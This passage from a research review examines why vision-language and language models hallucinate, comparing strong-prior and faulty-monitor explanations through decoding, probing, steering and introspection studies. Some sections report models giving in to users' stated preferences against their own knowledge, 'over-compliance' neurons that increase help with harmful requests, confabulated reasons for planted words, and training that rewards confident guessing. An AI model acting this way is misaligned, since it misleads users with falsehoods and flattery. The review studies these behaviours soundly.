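Poor counting alone would not explain why the models' errors cluster on the familiar number. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. This fits the idea that the background triggers a prior, though a plainer picture may also be easier to count from. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that some of the expectation comes from text.

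Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which every cell but one followed a pattern. The models could not have learned these patterns beforehand, but 43% of their answers about the odd cell matched what the surrounding cells implied. That expectation must have come from the picture itself, so "language prior" is too narrow a name for what these tests measure.

Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely reduced the bias. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but beyond that point, even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, showed similar biases.

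*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) ran a related test with classic visual illusions and found that many models kept the textbook answer after the picture had changed. The paper lists strong language priors among the possible causes, but also low image resolution, poorly separated visual features and a lack of training on pairs of pictures with opposite answers. The result is compatible with all of these causes.

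### Subtracting the expectation

A more direct test is to change the weight and see what happens. The best-known attempt is *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). The method runs the model twice, once with the real picture v and once with a copy v′ blurred by random noise. If L is the score that the model gives a possible next word, the method replaces it with

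L(v) + α[L(v) − L(v′)].

Suppose that the noisy copy leaves the model with nothing but its prior. In log odds, the first term is then prior + evidence, the bracket contains only the evidence, and the total is

prior + (1 + α) × evidence.

This is the change that the strong-prior theory implies. Suppose the scene makes the odds of a fork 9 to 1, but the visual evidence counts against a fork by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 in favor of a fork, so the model reports one with a probability of 69%. With α = 1, the visual evidence counts twice, so the odds become 9 to 16 and the probability falls to 36%.

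Contrastive decoding seemed to work on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" On one of its hardest sets, the method raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 75% to 80%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed that the assumption about the noisy copy is wrong. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use for much of this work. It answered "yes" to 39% of the questions in one set when the pictures were clear, but to only 28% when they were noisy. This drop is reasonable, because no chair is visible in a picture full of noise. The noisy copy therefore supplies evidence that the object is absent, and subtracting this evidence pushes the model towards "yes".

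Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to work out the hits and false alarms. If H and F are the two rates, H + F is twice the share of "yes" answers, and H − F is twice the accuracy minus 1. For Yin and colleagues' results this gives:

| Question set | Method | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
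| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |

A false alarm here is an object hallucination. On the COCO questions, contrastive decoding improved accuracy but more than tripled the hallucination rate. It lowered the criterion without raising sensitivity. Accuracy improved on COCO only because the model had been too reluctant to say "yes". On GQA, where the model already said "yes" too readily, accuracy fell.

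Yin and colleagues confirmed this with sham treatments. One changed the answer to "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" were about equally likely. It raised accuracy on the COCO questions to 89.6%, higher than with contrastive decoding.

A second confound was that many of the published gains came from models that picked each word at random according to its probability. Contrastive decoding includes a rule that first discards improbable words, which prevents many errors from random picks whatever the picture shows. This rule alone produced 1.2 of the 1.3 points that LLaVA-1.5 gained on the hardest GQA questions, and 1.6 of the 2.8 points it gained on the easiest. When the model wrote captions and always chose the most probable word, contrastive decoding increased the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

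The early success on POPE is therefore poor evidence that strong priors cause hallucination, and the later failure is poor evidence against that claim because the method did not change the weight as its designers intended.

Other versions come closer to isolating the prior. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes one that removes the picture completely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, set the visual features to zero and measured how much this lowered the log probability of each word. In LLaVA-1.5, the average drop was 0.39 in the first half of a caption and 0.07 in the second. The model seems to rely less on the picture as the caption goes on, but later words may still depend on it indirectly, because the words already written carry information from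 it.

If hallucinated words came mainly from the prior, this gap should identify them, but it did so only weakly. Zhao and colleagues report a score of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even among the words that depended least on the picture, only 1.6% were hallucinations, compared with 0.4% in one of the groups that depended on it most.

Penalising such words gave mixed results. On a 96-question benchmark judged by a GPT model, the penalty scored twice as high as the next-best method. But when LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions, an older method left fewer captions with an invented object than the penalty did.

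### Silencing and retraining attention heads

Other researchers look for the parts of the network that produce the error. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) began with heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention to the image dropped around invented objects. They then silenced heads one at a time, including some that had not shown this drop, and measured how the probability of the invented words changed. They kept the 32 heads out of 1,024 with the largest effects.

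Sandhu and colleagues retrained only those heads, using pairs of captions in which the human-written one was marked as better than the model's own hallucinated one. They also penalized object names whenever the 32 heads gave less than 8% of their attention to the image. On 400 new pictures, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%. In a separate comparison, retraining a random set of heads in the same layers had no effect.

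But the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of objects in the image that the model mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. A stricter criterion would produce both fewer false alarms and fewer hits. Shorter captions do not explain the whole effect. When Sandhu and colleagues stopped every caption at 64 tokens, the share with an invented object still fell from 28% to 21.5%, although the retrained model's captions remained much shorter.

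It is also unclear which theory the treatment fits. Retraining the heads may have increased the influence of the picture, which is the remedy implied by the theory of misweighted precision. The penalty works more like a reality threshold, since it holds back a word when a measure of its grounding is too low. Without the retraining, the penalty reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 31% but had no reliable effect on the share of object mentions that were invented.

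*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studies cases where the text contradicts the picture. It copies a single attention head's activity from a run without this conflict into a run with it, and finds that some heads promote the hallucination while others suppress it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) removes heads one by one to find those that affect hallucinated words more than accurate ones. Both methods show that particular heads affect hallucination, which correlations with attention cannot show.

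*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why removing certain attention heads reduces errors caused by a misleading prompt. The heads might copy the prompt's false claim into the answer, or they might reduce the model's reliance on the image. Their attention patterns did not show which explanation is correct. Only the second would be a fault in how the model weights evidence.

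Steering has a similar problem. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) gives a model a picture of an oddly coloured strawberry and compares its internal activity under two questions, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" Adding the difference to the model's hidden state moves its answer towards the picture or towards common knowledge. This could change how much weight the model gives the evidence relative to its prior. It could equally change which of the two questions the model answers, and "red" is the right answer to the second.

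### Information that never reaches the answer

Reweighting cannot recover an object that the vision encoder failed to register. To find out whether poor features cause the errors, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the encoder's output. Vo and colleagues' probe reached 95% accuracy on counting legs, a task the full models almost always failed.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. Open models often did little better than chance, although a direct readout of their encoders did well. The project's web page reports that the visual information remained usable throughout the model. Retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the connector. It also increased attention to the image and reduced the models' bias towards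 particular multiple-choice options.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shows that models can lose visual information at different points. On a set of ordinary photographs, probes of the encoder reached 98% in both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, but BLIP-2's written answers were right only 38% of the time and InstructBLIP's 70%. A probe near the output still reached 95% in InstructBLIP but only 58% in BLIP-2. So InstructBLIP kept the information almost to the end but did not always express it, whereas BLIP-2 had already lost much of it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise found that visual detail builds up over the early layers of the language model and drops in the later ones.

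Poor visual features explain some errors. *Response Wide Shut?* found that encoders capture little about how objects are arranged, which hurts answers to spatial questions. But weak features don't always cause wrong answers. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the processing of image tokens in three models and found that the language model could largely compensate.

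A successful probe does not prove that the model gave good evidence too little weight, because the probe learns from labelled examples how to read the features, and the language model may never have learned to read them. Giving more weight to a signal that the model cannot interpret would not help. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) supports this explanation for some tasks. Models were better at comparing things that have names than things that don't, even though probes found enough information about both. Teaching the models invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The models had lacked words for the shapes, which is a different fault from giving vision too little weight.

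Other errors do look like the result of giving the image too little weight. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant part of a picture and masked parts of the input to highlight it. Accuracy improved in four families of models without any training, so those models must already have been able to read the evidence.

### Pictures that are never missing

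*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers another explanation, based on training. It points out that training data never contain a question whose picture is missing or belongs to something else, so the training objective does not depend on how the model behaves in such cases. According to the paper, the model supplies the kind of picture that usually accompanies the question. Since people tend to photograph and scan noteworthy things, the imagined picture shows something noteworthy too.

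This would explain a result from Asadi and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. The prior need not be overweighted for this to happen, because without an image there is no evidence to outweigh. The error is in treating a missing image as present, which in Fleming's terms means that the prior for presence is too high.

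Asadi and colleagues also found that assuming a picture is present affects performance. Without pictures, leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. The picture was missing in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the model treated the question.

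Training can also teach a model to answer without relying on the image. The language model is trained extensively on text before it is given any images, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that this leaves little pressure to learn from them. In one of the paper's ten domains, access to the image raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Xie and Alanwar found the reverse in a robot, whose control model can ignore the instruction in favor of the image. When only the instruction showed which task to do, the model completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. When the layout of the scene already showed the task, the researchers swapped the instruction, and the model never completed the new task. Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model ignores whichever source was redundant in training, which would make the language prior one case of a more general effect.

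Answer bias is another rival explanation, and its direction varies. LLaVA-1.5 said "no" too often on most of POPE, but *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that models tend to be more confident when they say "yes". Researchers can separate answer bias from perception on a yes-or-no benchmark only if they report hits and false alarms separately. Even then, a strong prior can shift a model's threshold for saying "yes", just as answer bias can.

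### Does a cure reveal the cause?

Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, already treats it as settled that AI hallucinations are by-products of predictive inference, which arise when expectations dominate weak or ambiguous input. Part of the support for this view is a finding that strengthening the influence of the image reduces hallucination. But Luthra's own experiment measured how stable a language model's internal features are, and did not test what causes hallucinations.

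Luthra gives a second explanation, apparently without seeing it as a rival to the first. The brain checks what it generates against its senses, whereas most AI models lack the feedback to do so. This explanation is closer to a missing monitor than to a strong prior. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different repairs.

Giving the image more weight would reduce errors even in a model that already weighted it correctly, if the model's fault was a noisy signal or a tendency to answer "yes". An added check can be just as effective without changing the weighting. Miah and colleagues used a separate, frozen image encoder to test whether the image matched the question, and withheld the answer if it did not. This reduced the rate of confident answers without relevant visual evidence from at least 57% to 7.5%. The check served as a reality monitor, but its success does not show that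 the models had a faulty one of their own.

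## Do language models have a monitor that can fail?

Miah and colleagues added their check to a vision-language model as a separate program. A language model that answers factual questions may already contain some check, because it sometimes gives a made-up answer and sometimes answers "I don't know." Researchers have begun to find parts of the network that affect which of these it does.

### Familiar names

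In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to names. They broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a famous person. They then followed how the features excite and inhibit each other.

Haiku completes the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The completion is a guess, because Haiku has no information about a sportsman of that name. If a user asks in a conversation which sport he plays, Haiku's reply is an apology that it can't find a record of him.

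This refusal is the default. The conversation format alone activates "can't answer" features, and names activate features for unfamiliar people unless something inhibits those features. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers inhibit both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-person features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

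The same circuit helps explain a hallucination that the researchers had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model refused to answer. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

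Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With it they looked for features that responded to known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

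They then asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model about 100 unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every question. When they altered the weights so no layer could produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

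### Judging the question before there is an answer

A misfiring familiarity signal resembles a monitor error. The signal is separate from the stored facts about a person, it covers songs as well as players, and changing it changes what the model asserts. If it is active for a name the network has stored almost nothing about, the model presents a plausible guess as fact.

The circuit in Haiku also resembles a monitor that, like Michel's, must approve signals. Haiku refuses by default, so removing the familiarity signal should make it refuse more rather than hallucinate more. The unknown-name feature in Gemma works more like a veto, since Gemma answers more questions when the feature is removed. The effect of an ablation on hallucinations therefore depends on which part of the circuit it removes.

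But the signal appears too early to be a check on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues measured it at the last token of the name, before the model began its reply. At that point it can indicate whether the network is likely to have relevant facts, but not whether a particular fact is right. For example, the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that when prompted in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the familiarity features still works on this false claim.

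The signal also affects the content it is supposed to monitor. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. Strengthening the feature therefore also interferes with recall, unlike changing the label in Michel's scheme.

The circuit may be just a learned policy about when to answer. Developers train chat models on examples of refusals, and a simple rule that fits many of them is to decline when a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before chat training. This suggests that chat training connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. A network could learn this rule without any state that marks a statement as true or invented.

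A model would refuse the same questions whether its familiarity signal acts as a monitor, which marks content as real, or as a policy for when to answer. If the signal is a monitor, strengthening it should also affect how confident the model is in an invented fact and how it uses that fact later. The steering experiments mainly measured whether the model answered, so they don't show which it is.

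### Can a network represent that its own answer is false?

A monitor that checked the answer itself would need an internal state that differs between true and false statements. Many researchers have looked for such a state by training probes on a model's activity. They usually score a probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

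In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported a "truth direction", a single pattern of activity that separates true from false statements and works on topics the probe was not trained on. To test how much of this transfer the wording alone could explain, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a second classifier on the words without the model's activity. The results below are accuracies, and chance is again 0.5.

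| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording cannot explain why a probe trained on sizes also works on translations. But in the 13B model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements gets nearly every "smaller than" statement wrong. The classifier based on wording does too, so the probe has apparently learned something about the phrasing or the numbers instead of truth.

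Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a truth probe works also depends on the layer it is taken from. They trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from early layers were almost perfect on such statements but sorted negated ones backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers handled both. For arithmetic, the truth direction appeared only in later layers, and transfer got worse as statements took more steps to check. Asking the model to assess each statement also changed the direction.

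In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that probes still work when the wording changes between formal and informal, but often fail on negated statements or on text from another source.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that some truth directions in a model are more general than others. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts or logic, worked well on the others. They were much worse at detecting when the model gave in to a user. To create these cases, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again as a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55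 on these cases, but a probe trained on such cases scored above 0.95.

The network's activity therefore differs when the model gives in, even though its output sounds just as sure. Poulis and colleagues also mention earlier work in which probes disagreed with a model's output and were often better calibrated when the output was uncertain. This is the best evidence that a model can state something false while its internal states carry contrary information.

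It is weaker evidence for a monitor because these probes, like those of vision encoders, can succeed even if no part of the network uses the information they find. Ying and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by steering the model's activity along different truth directions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. A general truth direction would be the most natural basis for a monitor, yet it seems to do little to make what the model writes true.

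Giving in to a user also differs from inventing a fact, because a model that gives in has the correct answer, or at least the one it gave before. A model that never learned Kalai's birthday has no correct date to compare with its guess, so a probe could detect at most that the model is guessing.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this sort of warning in single neurons. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they collected 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the key words of its answer. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand.

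In Gemma-3-27B, these neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 65% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, the figures were 96% and 58%. The method generalised poorly in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43%, worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing it generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, rely on a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or help with a harmful request. Reducing it generally had the opposite effect. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety.

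A lower criterion for going along with the user fits this pattern better than either theory of hallucination does. A monitor that wrongly marks guesses as facts would have no obvious effect on how a model handles harmful requests. A model that gave its stored knowledge too much weight should resist a misleading passage, but these neurons made models more likely to accept it.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on two small models. The neurons they identified also predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma 3 4B on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions. But changing the neurons' activity had little effect on the models' accuracy.

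| Model and questions | Neurons silenced | No change | Activity doubled | Random neurons as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy slightly, though it should have raised accuracy if they caused false answers. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so silencing may have made the models refuse more often without making them state more falsehoods, but it did not restore correct answers.

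Cavus and colleagues also question whether these neurons are a unique set of hallucination neurons. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different set. If many neurons carry the same signal, silencing a few may have little effect, and that weak effect would be poor evidence that the signal is unimportant.

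Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.56 on other subjects. They conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature. However, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors in judging whether a sentence about finance was positive or whether code had a security flaw. These are misclassifications, and a signal for invented facts may not respond to them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general error signal than against a general signal for invented facts.

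### Making a planted word seem intended

Reality monitoring concerns where content came from, which familiarity features, truth probes and H-neurons do not measure directly. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reality monitoring by intervening in several Claude models. In the method, called concept injection, the experimenter records a model's activity in response to a word such as "bread", subtracts its average activity for other words, and adds the difference to the model's activity while it does something unrelated.

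In one experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly on about 20% of trials. It had to report the thought before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. When nothing was injected, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials.

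Another experiment comes closer to testing the monitoring of perception. Lindsey injected a concept while a model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to copy the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept therefore did not simply replace the text.

To test source attribution, Lindsey asked a model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation and injected the concept of bread while the model processed the original sentence, before the planted word. The model more often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the planted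 word did not have this effect. The matching concept also reduced the model's denials more than unrelated concepts injected as a control.

This intervenes directly on source attribution. The planted word stays the same, but changing the activity that came before it changes whether the model treats the word as its own. The model mistakes something external for something internal, which is the reverse of hallucination and the same error people make in the Perky effect. The mechanism also resembles the corollary discharge account of inner speech, in which a matching prediction marks a word as self-produced.

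The experiment does not show that the model has a separate monitor. The model might decide whether it meant a word by estimating how likely it was to say that word in context. Injecting "bread" raises that likelihood, as a stronger prior would, so even an accurate estimate would favour accepting the word. Lindsey considers possible mechanisms ranging from recomputing what the model would have said to consulting a stored intention. The planted-word effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, while the other two tests worked best about two-thirds of the way through, which suggests several mechanisms rather than one general monitor.

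### Noticing that something is odd

Follow-up work has focused on whether models detect injected concepts, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the planted-word experiment yet. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses, but it never named the right concept in more than 14%. When it named a wrong one, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept was.

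Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Mentioning the injected word earlier in the conversation helped the models name it more than it helped them detect an injection. Stopping the injection before the model replied also affected naming much more than detection. Both results suggest that detection and naming depend on different processes, but they don't show a double dissociation, which would also require a change that impaired detection and spared naming.

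In Michel's terms, a detector like this supplies a label without a pointer, because a model that keeps guessing "apple" has apparently not found the content.

A simpler explanation for some of these reports, according to *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), is that an injection may just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tried to rule this out with unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injections did not make the model say "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where its reports about itself stood out most, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16% of its coherent answers said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen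 reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims at that layer, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain all of its reports.

A model's denial is not conclusive either. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied that a concept had been injected, although activity in its inner layers registered the injection. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, finds that detection is strongest when models act as the assistant persona they learned in later training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to report injected concepts. A model's ability to report an internal state can therefore change even if the state itself does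 not.

The strength of an injection also affects what source models attribute it to. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, showed Gemma-3-27B a blank grey picture while they injected the concept of an object. At a low strength, the model never reported seeing the object. At twice that strength it did so on 23% of trials, and at four times on 51%. A monitor with a reality threshold, as in Dijkstra and Fleming's model of imagery, would behave this way. But a strong enough injection might simply push the object's name into whatever the model writes, including the part where it reports what it sees.

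### Guessing because it pays

Kalai and colleagues explain factual errors by comparing language models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns no points. This explanation requires neither a broken monitor nor misweighted evidence.

Suppose that a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and takes away k points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct is worth, on average,

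p − k(1 − p),

so answering pays whenever p > k/(1 + k). On most tests k is 0, and even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worth a try. If k were 3, a model should answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that everyone already uses, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive in place.

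Human feedback can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Training on those preferences then rewards a model more for making up a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance.

The cut-off k/(1 + k) is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. A model could estimate its certainty perfectly and still state many falsehoods if training had taught it to answer at almost any level of certainty. Raising the cut-off would then reduce hallucinations even though no monitor had failed. Successfully steering a refusal feature therefore does not show that a monitor had failed.

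The incentive to guess also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that H-neurons promote compliance. But those neurons already predicted errors in the base models, and later training changed them relatively little, so rewards for guessing during that training can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts applies to the earlier stage, when a model learns to continue text whether or not it has learned the relevant fact.

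A link between rarity and invention still appears in *PhantomBench* (2026), where models asked about concepts that don't exist respond much as they do to rare real ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, but a familiarity signal that is unreliable for rare names could produce the same result. The tracing and steering experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and small open models that are now old, so they don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 depend on the same circuit.

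Incentives explain why a model guesses at all, but not why it guesses in one case and declines in another. Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy, but when the Anthropic researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. The model and its training were the same both times, and the tracing suggests the difference was the familiarity of Karpathy's name. The case of Kalai's birthday, where the model guessed against instructions, is less clear. That model may have had a usable signal of its own uncertainty and been trained to override it, or it may have had no such signal.

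## Which interventions would tell the two causes apart?

Nobody designed the language models in these studies to contain a reality monitor, so researchers have to look for one and test it at the same time. A clearer experiment would use a network with a known monitor, damage one part at a time, and compare the results with each theory's predictions.

### A network with a monitor built in

The first part of the network is a generative model like Bogacz's, with two adjustable gains that set the precision of the prior and of the sensory evidence. The second part is a monitor that labels the model's estimate as real or imagined, and the network reports whatever the monitor labels real. A researcher can change the label without changing the estimate, or change the gains without changing the labelling rule.

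The monitor needs labelled examples, and *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2021) describes one way to supply them. In its model of the cortex, the senses drive low-level activity during waking and a generator drives it during dreaming. The discriminator learns to give opposite outputs in the two states, so it needs no external labels. The paper predicts that too little REM sleep would impair the discriminator, and that people might then mistake their own imagery for part of the world.

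In that model the generator and discriminator train against each other, so damage to one would soon change the other. For this test, it would be better to train the monitor separately from the generator and then freeze both. The generator should also train on both predictable and unpredictable scenes, with gains suited to each. A researcher can then create a prior fault by using the gain for a predictable scene in an unpredictable one. The precision is wrong for that scene, as the theory requires, but the network was trained with that gain.

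The main interventions are:

- Change each gain. Raising the prior's gain or lowering the sensory gain should pull the estimate towards the expectation.
- Shift the monitor's threshold. This should change the labels and leave the estimate alone.
- Add noise to the monitor. It should then mistake imagined signals for real ones and real ones for imagined.
- Silence the monitor. Reports should stop if the network needs the monitor's approval. If the monitor can only veto signals, imagined ones should start to pass as real.
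- Fix the monitor's output at "real". Every imagined signal should pass.
- Swap first-order states between runs, by copying the estimate from a damaged network into a healthy one and the reverse.

### Three observers

Suppose the network has to detect a spot on a grey screen. An input of 1 is a bright spot, −1 is a dark spot, and 0 is an empty screen. The network's prior favours a bright spot, with a mean of 1. The monitor labels an estimate real if its absolute value exceeds the threshold.

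| | Healthy | Prior fault | Monitor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of prior and of evidence | 1 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Reality threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Empty screen (0) | 0.2: reports nothing | 0.8: reports a bright spot | 0.2: reports a bright spot |
| Dark spot (−1) | −0.6: reports a dark spot | 0.6: reports a bright spot | −0.6: reports a dark spot |
| Faint dark spot (−0.5) | −0.2: reports nothing | 0.7: reports a bright spot | −0.2: reports a dark spot |
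| Imagined tone of strength 0.3 | Labelled imagined | Labelled imagined | Labelled real |

Both faulty observers report a bright spot on an empty screen, so that trial cannot distinguish them. A dark spot can, because only the observer with the faulty prior gets it wrong. If the dark spot is faint, all three observers give different answers. The imagined tone also distinguishes the two faults, because lax monitoring makes an observer mistake it for a real one, but a strong prior for bright spots doesn't affect it.

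Real inputs are noisy. If the noise has the variance that a sensory precision of 4 implies, the observer with the monitor fault reports a bright spot on 60% of empty screens and a dark spot on another 23%. The observer with the prior fault reports a bright spot on nearly all of them and almost never a dark one. These two faults differ in severity, but lowering the prior's precision from 16 to about 7.7 equalizes the observers' false report rates at 83%, and the observer with the prior fault still almost never reports a dark spot. Hallucinations that contradict the expectation are therefore evidence of a lax monitor.

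*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends the same sort of control for language models. Removing a model's core parameters made it much worse at language in general, which could explain why its activity no longer matched brain recordings as well. The paper therefore suggests removing different sets of parameters whose loss causes equal overall damage.

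A network could also hallucinate with neither fault. If stray activity added 0.6 to every estimate in the healthy observer, an empty screen would produce an estimate of 0.8, the same as with the prior fault. Lowering the input from 0 to −1 would tell the two apart. The estimate would fall by 0.8 with the stray activity, as it does in the healthy observer, but by only 0.2 with the prior fault. How much the estimate changes with the input is therefore a better sign of misweighted precision than the size of any one estimate.

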